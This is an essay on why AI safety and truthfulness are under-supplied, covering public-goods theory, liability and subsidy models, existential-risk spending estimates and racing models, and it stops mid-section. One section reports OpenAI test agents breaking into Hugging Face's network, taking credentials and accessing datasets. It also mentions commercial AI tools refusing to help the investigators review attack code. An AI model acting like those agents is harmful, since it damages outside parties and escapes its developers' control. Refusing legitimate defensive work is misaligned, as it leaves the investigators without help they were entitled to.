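# Public goods and private gains in AI development: why safety and truthfulness are under-supplied, and what could correct it

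## What makes safety and truthfulness public goods?

AI companies decide how much money and time to spend on making their systems safe and accurate, but these decisions also affect many people who aren't their customers. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack protects the hospital the attacker was targeting, even if the hospital never bought anything from the developer. A chatbot that makes false medical claims can mislead people who only hear them second-hand. Because the developer spends all the money and time but gets only part of the benefit, it will probably supply too little safety and accuracy. Economists developed this theory long before anyone applied it to AI, mostly by thinking about lighthouses, national defence and pollution.

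Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, matter most here. Their safety effort is the money, computing power, staff or time they spend to make a system less likely to cause harm. A system is truthful if it does not state falsehoods or create false beliefs.

### Public goods, externalities and free riding

In economics, a public good is non-rival, meaning one person can use it without leaving less for others, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can keep non-payers out. The word "public" has little to do with who provides it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Bob pays for a streetlight but cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by it. A good can have one of these properties without the other. A cinema can seat one more viewer at no loss to the rest but can turn away anyone without a ticket, which makes the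 film a club good. Fish stocks are the reverse, since anyone can catch the fish and each catch leaves fewer. Rice has neither property and is an ordinary private good.

Goods can move between these categories. Radio broadcasts were public goods until digital technology let broadcasters exclude people who had not paid, and a patent can restrict the use of an idea that everyone could otherwise use. AI developers make a similar choice when they decide whether to publish a safety technique or keep it to themselves.

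An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in the decision. The standard harmful example is factory smoke, and the standard helpful one is a beekeeper's bees pollinating the orchard next door. Every public good creates externalities, but many externalities don't involve a public good. The bees' pollination, for example, is not a public good because bees working in one orchard can't work in another at the same time.

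When an action has externalities, its private return differs from its social return. The private return is what the action earns the firm that takes it, and the social return is what the action is worth to everyone, including the firm. A textbook chapter also titled *Public Goods* estimates that perhaps a third or a half of the social benefit of new inventions spills over to others. The inventor keeps the rest, which is one reason firms invent things without being made to. A public good in the strict sense is an extreme case, in which whoever pays for it keeps almost none of the benefit.

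Free riding means enjoying a benefit that others provide, and so contributing too little oneself. The encyclopedia gives the example of a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally, so it makes sense to build it. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If only one pays, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100. Bob therefore does better by not paying, whatever Sally does. If she pays, he gains 100 instead of 25, and if she doesn't, he gains nothing instead of losing 50. Sally reasons the same way, so neither pays and the station isn't built.

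The problem gets worse as more people are involved. David Hume made this point in the eighteenth century, in a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*: two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people will each look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. The economist Mancur Olson later built a general theory of groups on this kind of reasoning. There are only a few frontier developers, which ought to help them reach agreements with each other, but the billions of people who would gain from their care have no practical way to pool their money and pay for it.

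### How much is enough?

The rule for how much of a public good to provide comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who set out his theory in 1954 on just two and a half pages, as Pickhardt recounts in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (2009). With a private good, each buyer stops when one more unit is worth no more than its price. With a public good everyone uses the same unit, so its value is what it is worth to all of them added together. Society should provide more until the summed marginal benefits equal the marginal cost:

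MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MBᵢ is the benefit that person i gets from one more unit, and MC is the cost of that unit. If the unit costs $100 and is worth $1 to each of 500 people, society should buy it, even though none of them would buy it alone. In practice, nobody can observe the individual benefits, and people have a reason to understate them if what they report affects what they pay.

An invented example shows how large the gap can get. Suppose a developer spends s million dollars on safety, and the total benefit to everyone, again in millions of dollars, is

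B(s) = 40√s

The square root represents diminishing returns. The first million dollars of spending produces a benefit of $40 million, while the hundredth produces only about $2 million. The marginal benefit is the slope of this curve, 20/√s, and the marginal cost of each dollar spent is $1. Samuelson's condition sets the two equal, so 20/√s = 1, which gives √s = 20 and s = 400. The socially optimal level of safety spending is therefore $400 million.

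If the developer keeps only a quarter of the benefit, perhaps through extra sales and fewer lawsuits, its own benefit is 10√s, with a slope of 5/√s. It stops spending where 5/√s = 1, at s = 25, which is a sixteenth of what it would spend if it kept the whole benefit.

Spending $25 million produces a total benefit of $200 million, for a net gain of $175 million. Spending $400 million, the social optimum, produces a benefit of $800 million, for a net gain of $400 million. Stopping at $25 million therefore costs society $225 million, which is less than the $375 million drop in spending but still large. A developer that spent the full $400 million out of goodwill would get back $200 million and lose the other $200 million.

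The one-sixteenth figure depends on the shape of the curve. With a square root, a developer that keeps a share k of the benefit spends k² of the optimum. With a logarithm, a developer that keeps a quarter of the benefit would spend a quarter of the optimum. Nobody knows the true curve for AI safety. That the developer spends too little is much more certain than the size of the shortfall, because it holds whenever returns diminish smoothly and the developer keeps only part of them.

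### Sorting what "AI safety" covers

The term "AI safety" covers economically quite different activities, and the argument that they are under-supplied is much stronger for some than for others.

Published safety research comes closest to a pure public good. Once a developer publishes a method for inspecting a model's internal workings, every other developer can use it, including competitors. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They argue that intellectual property can restrict such knowledge for a while, but that the knowledge eventually influences practice across a field where open preprints and open-source code are common. By contrast, the computing power, funding and specialist staff needed for the research are rival and excludable. For example, a researcher hired by one company is not available to another.

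The care a developer takes with its own model is better described as an action with an externality. Testing before release and protecting the model from theft are private decisions that affect strangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an AI system that lets people make intimate imagery of someone without consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not reflected in the cost of developing the product. The incentive to prevent harm weakens further when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Other people cannot use the care itself, but everyone shares the low level of danger that results from it, and nobody can opt out or exclude others.

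Developers can also hurt one another. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless AI developer could devastate the whole industry, and cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as a parallel. Public trust in AI then works like a public good within the industry, because every company gains from it but has a reason to leave the expensive work of preserving it to competitors.

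Reliability that customers notice is largely a private good, and markets supply it well. A coding assistant that deletes its user's files will lose that user, and a company that pays for a dependable model gets the dependability it paid for. Even so, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a model in which the provider of the underlying AI model may invest too little because it is not fully paid for the surplus it creates. Markets also depend on customers noticing quality, and some AI output is closer to what economists call a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it.

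Truthfulness has both private and public benefits. A correct answer about a train time is a private benefit to the person who asked. An accurate shared stock of information, such as the scientific literature or sound news, is a public good. One person's use of it leaves just as much for others, and people who did nothing to maintain it still benefit from having better-informed neighbours. False output from AI models degrades that stock. Any one falsehood does little damage, and almost none of that damage falls on the developer whose model produced it.

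Society's capacity to verify claims is also treated as a public good in *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a theoretical model of what happens when people rely on AI for their thinking. Everyone benefits from a population that can scrutinise AI output, train the next generation and correct mistakes in common knowledge. Someone who hands a task to an AI takes account of the skill she may lose, but has no reason to consider how losing another competent checker affects everyone else. On this account, users create an externality as well as developers, and even a perfectly truthful AI would not remove the one users create.

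### Total effort, best effort and the weakest contributor

How much harm free riding does depends on how contributions combine. The economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods on this basis in his book *Why Cooperate?*, and the research group AI Impacts (2016) reproduced his scheme and applied it to AI.

| Supply depends on | Barrett's examples | Is an agreement hard to enforce? |
|---|---|---|
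| Total effort of all countries | Climate change mitigation, ozone protection | Yes |
| The single best effort | Asteroid defence, knowledge | Not normally |
| The weakest individual effort | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | Yes, unless coordination alone is enough |
| Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons, bans on nuclear testing | Yes |
| Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time, for oil tankers | No, once enough countries take part |

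Barrett wrote about countries, but his reasoning also applies to companies. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* traces the classic example of the weakest-link case to Hirshleifer in 1983. In that example, the inhabitants of an island each build a stretch of dyke. The lowest stretch determines how well the island withstands a flood, so extra height anywhere else is wasted.

A research breakthrough is a best-effort good. Blomquist and colleagues put advances in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) in this category because one success can serve everybody. AI Impacts classed the technical problem of controlling a superintelligent system the same way, and expected that governments would make a substantial attempt at it if they were not racing each other. Developers still have a reason to free ride. In the earlier example, suppose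 a second developer also gains a quarter of the benefit from published research. Once the first has spent $25 million, the second gets $50 million of benefit for free and would get back less than a dollar for spending one of its own, so it spends nothing. Much safety research is also incremental, and its progress depends more on total effort than on any single breakthrough.

A developer's care with its own model looks more like the dykes, at least for the worst outcomes. If a single stolen or uncontrolled model could do catastrophic damage, the most careful developer cannot make up for the least careful. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to disease surveillance, which has to cover every country because an outbreak can start in any of them. For everyday harms, total effort is often the better description, since each developer that blocks fraud prevents some of it. But when fraudsters can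 switch to the tool with the fewest safeguards, protection depends more on the weakest link. Holding back a dangerous model altogether is a matter of mutual restraint, like the nuclear test bans.

The benefit of a weakest-link good depends on whoever spends the least on it. Suppose two developers produce a total benefit of 40√s, where s is the lower of their two spending levels and all amounts are in millions of dollars, and each developer keeps a quarter of the benefit. Neither gains by spending more than the other. If they spend the same amount, up to $25 million each, neither gains by spending less, because its cut would reduce the benefit for both. Any matching level from zero to $25 million is therefore stable, and two developers who trust each other can raise their spending from zero to $25 million each without any enforcement. They will not go further on their own, though the best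 level for society in this example is $100 million each.

The shared stock of information depends mainly on total effort, because many sources add truth or falsehood to it. Reliability that customers notice doesn't belong in the scheme, because the people who want it can buy it. Safety-assessment standards are harder to classify. Blomquist and colleagues put them under total effort and warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. But Barrett's coordination category seems to fit at least as well for agreeing on a standard, since developers start to leave when complying with it costs money.

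### Doubts about the label

Blomquist and colleagues accept the core of the economic argument, which is that safety knowledge is often non-rival and hard to keep from others, that companies bear the costs of safety measures while others share the benefits, and that both companies and states are tempted to free ride. They add that a powerful state may supply some safety for its own reasons and benefit everyone else as a side effect. Their doubts are about using "global public good" as a guide to action.

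Calling AI safety a job for all humanity could dilute the responsibility that now naturally falls on a few leading companies and governments. This is a fair concern about rhetoric, but it does not affect the economic argument, which attributes an externality to whoever takes the risky action.

They also worry that companies may fund fewer safety advances if they expect to pay for developing each one and then have to share it. In the worked example, forced sharing shrinks the quarter that the developer keeps, so a sharing rule without funding could make the shortage worse.

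Uniform safety requirements could also be unfair to poorer countries. A handful of states develop frontier AI and most only use it, so the requirements could slow poorer countries' access to the technology even though the risks originate elsewhere. Climate negotiators answered the same objection with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Samuelson's condition determines how much of the good to provide, but not who should pay for it.

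The most serious doubt about the economic argument is what Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox", which is that some safety work is hard to separate from making models more powerful. This includes much research on alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend) and improvements in reliability. States may not want to share such work with rivals, and companies can present ordinary capability research as safety, a practice known as "safety-washing". Developers also have a commercial reason to fund safety research that makes their models more capable and to keep the results secret. Other safety work, such as incident-response protocols, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content, is separate from capability research. Work that only makes the world safer needs funding from other sources.

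## How much safety will the market pay for, and how large is the shortfall?

The market already rewards reliability that customers notice, and accidents can damage a company's reputation. If a travel agency's chatbot insults customers or gives them bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses business, and the developer that supplied the AI model may lose the agency as a customer. That gives the developer a selfish reason to spend money on safety.

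### One provider and several competing clients

Tsoy worked out how far this reason goes in a market where one company provides an AI model and several competing firms, such as rival travel agencies, pay to use it. The AI model lowers each firm's costs, but it sometimes causes accidents. These cost the firm money through lost reputation or penalties, while the provider bears no direct cost. Events happen in this order:

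1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over its fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add with data of its own.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and customer demand sets the prices.

At each step the companies look ahead to the later ones. A firm's cost of producing one unit is

c = a + b / D^β

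Here D is the amount of safety data behind the firm's version of the AI model, and a is the cost that would remain even with perfect training. The second term is the cost of avoidable accidents, where b sets its size and β sets how quickly data reduces it. If β is 1, doubling the data halves this cost.

The provider's data helps every firm, but it fits each firm's work less well than the firm's own data. Tsoy therefore counts n of the provider's examples as n^ρ of the firm's, with ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ is one half, 10,000 of the provider's examples count as 100 of the firm's.

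A firm adds data until the last example costs as much as it saves. Each firm therefore has a target for D and tops up whatever the provider has supplied to reach it. If the provider spends more, the firms spend less, but the total never falls.

Each firm aims for more data than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, but some of the extra sales are taken from rivals, which is a gain for the firm but not for the industry. With five firms, β equal to 1, and products that are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm aims for about 1.9 times the amount of data that would maximise total profit.

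Industry profit is a poor measure of what is good for the public, so Tsoy also uses "market welfare", which adds consumers' gains from the products to that profit. Firms can also aim for more data than would maximise market welfare, but only if competition is intense. Two firms never do. Five firms do once the substitutability of their products passes about 0.6, though in the example with 0.8 they aim for only about 9% more. The firms' own data target falls as their number grows, because each has less profit to protect.

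The provider has a weaker incentive. It gains from safety only because clients will pay a higher fee for a safer AI model, and it negotiates that fee after it has already spent the money on safety. Each firm then bargains for a share of the gain. Suppose the provider gets half, charges flat subscriptions, and ρ is one half. As long as the firms are still adding data of their own, the provider will collect only about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry, because its share is squared, as in the earlier invented example. Together the firms would be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates alone. The provider's shortfall is larger if it charges by usage.

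Firms that add their own safety work make up for the provider's shortfall, so their products are no less safe. The loss is that each firm pays separately for what the provider could have bought once for all of them. If the firms add nothing and rely on the provider, the products may be less safe, but not necessarily, because rivalry between the firms raises what they will pay for a safer AI model.

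Tsoy then adds regulation. A minimum standard for the firms' products has no effect if it is below their existing target. If it is above the target, the firms add data until they comply, and the provider invests at least as much as before. A minimum standard for the provider's AI model also never lowers total safety, and a moderate one always benefits the industry as long as the firms still add data. In an earlier model with one provider and one firm, weak standards can backfire, but Tsoy does not find that effect. If either kind of standard is too strict, the firms stop using the AI model or the provider leaves the market.

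Fines increase safety by raising the cost of accidents, but they reduce profits. Subsidies increase safety without reducing profits, but somebody has to fund them. They should go to the firms if the firms are investing, and otherwise to the provider. A subsidy to the provider can also replace the payment that the firms failed to organise, and the regulator could recover some of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider has no effect in this model, because the provider passes the cost back to them through higher fees.

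These results are theoretical and use no data from actual AI markets. They also assume that regulators enforce standards perfectly and that safety training never makes the model less useful. The most important limit is that Tsoy covers only frequent, modest accidents whose cost reaches a company in the supply chain, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. The main measure of market welfare also excludes direct harm to consumers from accidents. The results therefore support the optimistic view of the market when the harm is a toxic reply or bad booking advice, but they provide little evidence about harm to people outside the market.

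### Where customer demand stops

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI said it was running two models, one of them unreleased, in a test environment with reduced safety restrictions, according to Jacobs, in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. One agent obtained an access key and moved deeper into Hugging Face's network. California later alleged in a legal complaint that about 700 agents were involved and that the attack lasted about two and a half days, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report that draws on NBC News.

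Hugging Face had no part in the decision to run the test, but it bore much of the cost. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached some internal datasets and several of its credentials, though the company found no tampering with public models. SGGP adds that the agents accessed five customer datasets. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, Hugging Face then had to rebuild the affected infrastructure, replace the stolen credentials and bring in outside forensic experts. Commercial AI tools refused to process the attack code because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open model on its own systems to review more than 17,000 actions.

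Instead of suing, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what the agents had done and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for researchers who build security tools. Constantin reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had agreed to neither demand by 27 July. Delangue was asking for a contribution to a public good, since the records and tools would help defenders everywhere, and the $100 million is not an estimate of the damage.

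OpenAI did face consequences. It paused some of its training after the incident. In September a public-interest law group sued it (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The group asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI called the case meritless (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). In November California also sued, alleging that OpenAI had tested a dangerous product without adequate safeguards and misled the public. The state's attorney general called the attack "one of 80 known incidents" (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If California wins, the incident could cost OpenAI much more.

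These costs come from courts and governments, though, while the case for the market depends on customers, and there is little sign that customers left. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that in December OpenAI agreed to keep supplying SpaceX's coding tool and to expand access to its newest models. OpenAI, not SpaceX, had planned to end the contract, because it wasn't confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. This is only one customer, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI lost no business elsewhere, but it fits the economic argument. OpenAI reported that the incident did not affect customer data or commercial services, presumably meaning its own. A company that buys a coding model has no obvious reason to pay more, or to switch supplier, because the developer's test harmed somebody else.

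Some security researchers blamed human error, in particular a test environment that OpenAI may not have isolated properly. If they are right, better isolation might have prevented the incident. Whatever the cause, OpenAI could have taken the precaution, but Hugging Face suffered much of the harm.

This was also an unusually easy case for holding a developer to account, because there was one known victim and one known developer, and the public could connect them within two weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains why most cases will be harder. Developers don't publish full information about how they manage risk, which makes harm harder to trace. Responsibility is also spread across the model's developer, the companies that build applications on it, those that deploy them, and the users. It is still unclear whether existing liability law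 can handle this. A developer that delays a release for more testing may also lose market share to a less careful one. Researchers have studied this problem in detail using models of races.

### What is it worth to prevent a catastrophe?

For the risks that Tsoy leaves out, the economist Charles Jones has estimated how much society should be willing to spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of a statistical life. This is the figure that US government agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, and it is about $10 million. It describes what small reductions in risk are worth when many people share them, and isn't meant as the price of any particular person's life. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth

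1% × $10 million = $100,000

per person. That is more than a year of US economic output per person, which is about $85,000. But the payment protects decades of remaining life, so it makes sense to spread it out. If the danger will arrive within 10 to 20 years, it comes to roughly 5–10% of income each year.

Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States reduced economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. He claims only that people have accepted large losses to avoid a risk of this size, not that 4% was the right amount.

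The $100,000 figure assumes that money can actually remove the risk. To allow for the possibility that it can't, Jones derives a rule for the share of income, s, that society should spend:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so a value of $10 million is about 180 years of the average American's consumption. With deliberately low values of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, the product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, which is the share of GDP society should spend.

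The full version adds diminishing returns. In the baseline case there is a one-time 1% risk of extinction about ten years from now, and even unlimited spending could remove only half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half, which would bring the risk down from 1% to 0.75%. Future generations count for nothing. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

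| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts, equal in size to today's population | 29.5% |

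Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which several of these values varied at once, with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%.

The cases where the best spending is zero matter because a small drop in the estimated risk can take the best budget from trillions of dollars to nothing. Jones gives the example of a 0.1% risk, at which the best spending is zero if everything else stays at the baseline. Solving his equation with the other baseline values gives a cutoff of about 0.25%, below which the model recommends spending nothing. At a risk of 1%, it recommends more than $4 trillion a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, which is well above the cutoff, though these are guesses about something that has never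 happened.

The effectiveness of safety spending is even harder to estimate. We have no track record to show whether spending a year's GDP would remove a twentieth of the removable risk, half of it or nearly all of it. Jones reasonably tries a wide range of values, but the average of 8.1% then partly reflects the range he chose. His more cautious claims are easier to defend. In slides from August 2025, he calls it "straightforward" to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion.

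The conclusion also doesn't depend on unusual ethics. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even without counting people who might live in the far future.

Jones's starting figure can also show how little of this value reaches a developer. Suppose a safety measure cuts the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. At $10 million a life, that is worth $1,000 to each American and about $340 billion to all of them. Extinction would also wipe out the full value of a developer worth $1 trillion, so the measure is worth one ten-thousandth of that, or $100 million, to its shareholders. Their gain as owners is about 0.03% of the benefit to Americans alone. If the measure costs $1 billion, society should buy it because the benefit is hundreds of times the cost, but a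 profit-maximising company should not. Some founders and employees surely care about more than the share price, but any safety spending that results comes from their goodwill and not from the market.

### How far actual spending falls short

Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount of spending is "way bigger than anything we're spending now." Gilson puts the recommended minimum of 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

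Current spending is much harder to estimate. One of the few attempts to compare it with what Jones recommends is a pseudonymous forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025). Three OOMs, or orders of magnitude, is a factor of a thousand. The post puts Jones's recommended range at $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, so a gap that large would mean actual spending is below $290 million measured against the low end, or below $1.5 billion against the high end. This is weak evidence, because the author wrote the post with AI help and the upper figure doesn't match the 8% of GDP it is supposed to represent, which would be about $2.3 trillion.

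Still, the shortfall would be large even if the spending estimates were much too low. If actual spending were $3 billion a year, roughly ten times the lower figure, it would be about 1% of Jones's $310 billion and 3% of the $100 billion he considers easy to justify. Correcting the spending figure alone would close the gap only if safety already received something like $100 billion a year.

The size of the shortfall depends heavily on what counts as safety spending. Total spending would be much larger if it included all the work that makes AI models dependable for paying customers, but the market already funds that work. Jones's "spending" also need not go to research. His Covid figure measures the economic activity people gave up, and his slides list slowing down and concentrating on narrower AI, such as systems for medical research, as possible ways to reduce the risk. A country could "spend"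 1% of GDP by accepting slightly slower growth, so the comparison does not show that safety researchers could productively use $310 billion next year.

Expert opinion also suggests a shortfall but doesn't measure its size. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts thought that safety research should have "more" or "much more" priority, up from 68% the year before. When the question gave more examples of frequent, minor problems such as biased decisions, the combined share stayed the same but fewer people chose "much more". This suggests that the experts see the biggest gap in work on rare and severe risks, which is also where customers have the least reason to pay. However, the survey covers only attitudes, and people can say that something deserves more priority without saying what should get less.

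If the risk of an AI catastrophe is anywhere near 1% and money can reduce it, the evidence supports a large shortfall in spending to reduce it, but not a precise figure. Everyday reliability may have little or no shortfall.

### Is AI itself under-supplied?

Developers don't bear the harms counted so far, but they don't collect most of AI's benefits either. If a doctor uses a chatbot to catch a disease early, the patient may gain years of life, while the developer gets a small part of a monthly subscription. The economist William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), estimated that innovators in the United States kept only about 2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices and better products. The textbook estimate mentioned earlier is much higher, with inventors keeping half or more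 of the benefit. If AI is like the innovations Nordhaus studied, the market may be producing too little of it, and anything that slows it down deprives people of large benefits that are easy to overlook.

Jones's earlier work shows how much people could lose if AI is delayed. He imagined an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone, and asked how much risk people should accept. With one standard assumption about how much people value extra income, the answer was 33%. When he assumed that extra income matters less to people who are already rich, the answer fell to 2% or less. But if the AI also cured enough diseases to halve mortality rates, even cautious people should accept a risk of about 25%, because they already face a high risk of dying from other causes.

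These results concern whether to develop AI at all, while the 15.8% figure concerns how much to spend on reducing the risk once development is going ahead. Both can be right, because a technology can be worth a 2% risk of disaster and still justify spending a great deal to bring that risk down to 1%. If AI's benefits are enormous, a catastrophe that prevents people from enjoying them is a greater loss.

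More fundamentally, Nordhaus's estimate is about the total amount of investment, while the argument about safety is about how developers divide it. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget to split between making its AI more capable and making it safer, with the same square-root returns as in the earlier example. If it keeps 2% of the benefit from each, as in the situation Nordhaus describes, its budget will be too small, but it will divide that budget as society would want. If it keeps 2% of the benefit from capability but only 1% of the benefit from safety, its ratio of capability spending to safety spending will be four times what society would want. This distortion is the square of the ratio between the two shares, so scaling both shares equally doesn't change it.

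Which share is smaller depends on who benefits. The two shares should be close for safety work that users notice and will pay for. But when the work protects people who never deal with the developer, as better isolation of OpenAI's test would have protected Hugging Face, the developer has nobody to charge. A general subsidy for AI would then raise total investment without changing the split, and too little of it would still go to safety work that protects outsiders.

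## Why does competition between developers reduce safety?

Even without rivals, a developer would do too little to protect outsiders, but it could at least take its time. When it has rivals, it falls behind them whenever it stops to test. This kind of competition is a race, meaning that developers are rewarded for being earlier than their rivals.

Research on how races affect AI safety consists mostly of mathematical models. These can show which assumptions lead to recklessness, but they don't measure how much racing has reduced safety so far.

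### Cutting corners to arrive first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, set by chance between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

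A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the rival's AI would have worked with probability s and its success would have cost the team e. On the other side, the team adds d to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one in n if there are n teams. The teams stop cutting when these balance:

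s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build AI first. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, each chooses a safety level s equal to μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. Here n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them (from 0 to 1), and μ is how much capability matters relative to risk-taking in winning the race. With μ = 1 and the highest enmity, two teams choose s = 1/2, giving a 50% chance of disaster, while five choose s = 1/5, giving an 80% chance. If enmity falls by half, two teams take no risk, but five still run a 60% risk.

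Surprisingly, the risk can rise when teams know more about their capabilities. In the example with two hostile teams, it rises from 50% to about 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's capability is public. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut precautions to stay ahead. The teams in this example learn how capable they are, not how careful, so the result is not an argument against letting auditors check a developer's precautions.

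More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners on safety. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Armstrong and colleagues' formula suggests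 that this is partly because a team's precautions only matter if that team wins, and each extra rival makes winning less likely.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firms only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the risk is so high that the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway.

An invented example shows how this can be rational. Two firms are deciding whether to build AGI. If it goes well, the winner gains 100 and the loser gets nothing. If it goes badly, each firm loses 300, whoever built it. The risk of its going badly is 30%. A firm that builds AGI alone can expect

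0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20

so neither firm would build it if it had no rival. But suppose the other firm is already racing. A firm that drops out still faces the catastrophe and can expect −90. If it races with an even chance of winning, it can expect 35 − 90 = −55. That is a terrible result, but it is better than −90. Dziuda gave the same explanation in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026): firms that will suffer the catastrophe either way "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

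The expected loss of 90 is in both figures, so it does not affect the choice. If the loss from a catastrophe were 3,000 instead of 300, racing would still be better by 35. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different kind of model, which treats the race as an investment that firms can make at any time. It uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it, and it rejects the idea that the prospect of a large enough shared catastrophe will deter them.

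This may explain why some executives warn about AI and call for regulation while investing billions of dollars in it. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School that firms may support a rule that binds all competing developers at once, because it relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety. In the invented example, both firms would gain from a ban. But a company can also call for regulation for less admirable reasons, such as to hinder smaller competitors, and the model offers no way to distinguish these motives.

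Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer depends on how many firms there are. Below the critical number of firms, AGI becomes safer because firms that want to survive to enjoy it spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above that number, more resources make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with few developers.

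### How much danger justifies a month's delay?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the pressure to race. Its model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to use for capability research. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system, can start at any developer and wipes out the value of all of them.

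Delay reduces the danger because researchers keep learning about safety in the meantime, so each new level of capability arrives when they know more. Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened yet. Adding up the months gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

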